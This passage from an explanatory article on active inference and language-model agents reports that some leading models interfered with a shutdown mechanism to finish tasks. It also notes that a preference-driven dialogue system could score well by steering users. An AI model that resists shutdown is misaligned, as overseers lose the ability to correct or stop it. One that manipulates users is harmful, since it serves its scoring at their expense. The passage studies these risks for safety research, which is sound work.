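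Even agents with identical preferences may come into conflict. A commenter on the essay imagined cloning an agent and putting both copies in an environment that can support only one. Each copy wants the resources for itself, so they have to compete. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said the essay should have taken more account of game theory.

### Language-model agents

Today's language-model agents have no table of preferences for an operator to edit. Their goals come from training and instructions, and nobody can read those goals off as a probability distribution. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) nevertheless describes language models as atypical active inference agents. The models learn to predict text much as a brain learns to predict its sensory input, and their outputs change the world. In 2023, they lacked a fast loop for perceiving the effects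 of their actions and learning from them.

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the loop by training new models on published text written by earlier ones, training on conversations with users, or updating models continuously. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more self-aware and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions. Current agents receive the results of their actions while they work, but they consider this only a minimal loop because the results don't change the model itself. The paper includes no experiment. Resistance to shutdown wouldn't confirm its prediction, because an agent trained to finish tasks could resist for that reason alone.

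*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found in 2026 that some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete an unfinished task. The paper cautions that when a model chooses to keep running in the paper's own tests, this doesn't show that the model has a motive to survive. *SurvAIval* (2026) likewise defines self-preservation by what an agent does, such as preventing, delaying or reversing its shutdown or retraining. The room agent shows how a task alone could lead to this behaviour, but it can't show that the same thing happens inside a language model.

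Restricting which tools an agent may use corresponds to removing policies from an active inference agent, and it works whatever the agent's goals are. Changing the goal requires new instructions or more training, and the results are less certain than those of editing an active inference agent's preferences (C). The *Guarded Gradient-Based* paper investigates another option, altering a small model's internal activity so that it accepts shutdown while its other answers stay the same.

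A few projects combine the two kinds of system. *Orchestrator* (2025) uses active inference to coordinate small teams of language-model agents, but its experiments cover only artificial mazes. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a dialogue system that models the user and scores each possible action by expected free energy, using an explicit preference distribution over its next observations. An operator could edit that distribution, as in the room. But those observations depend on the user, so the system can score well by steering the user towards the preferred responses. The preferences also affect only how the system chooses among the actions it considers, so editing them can't make it take a safer action it didn't consider.
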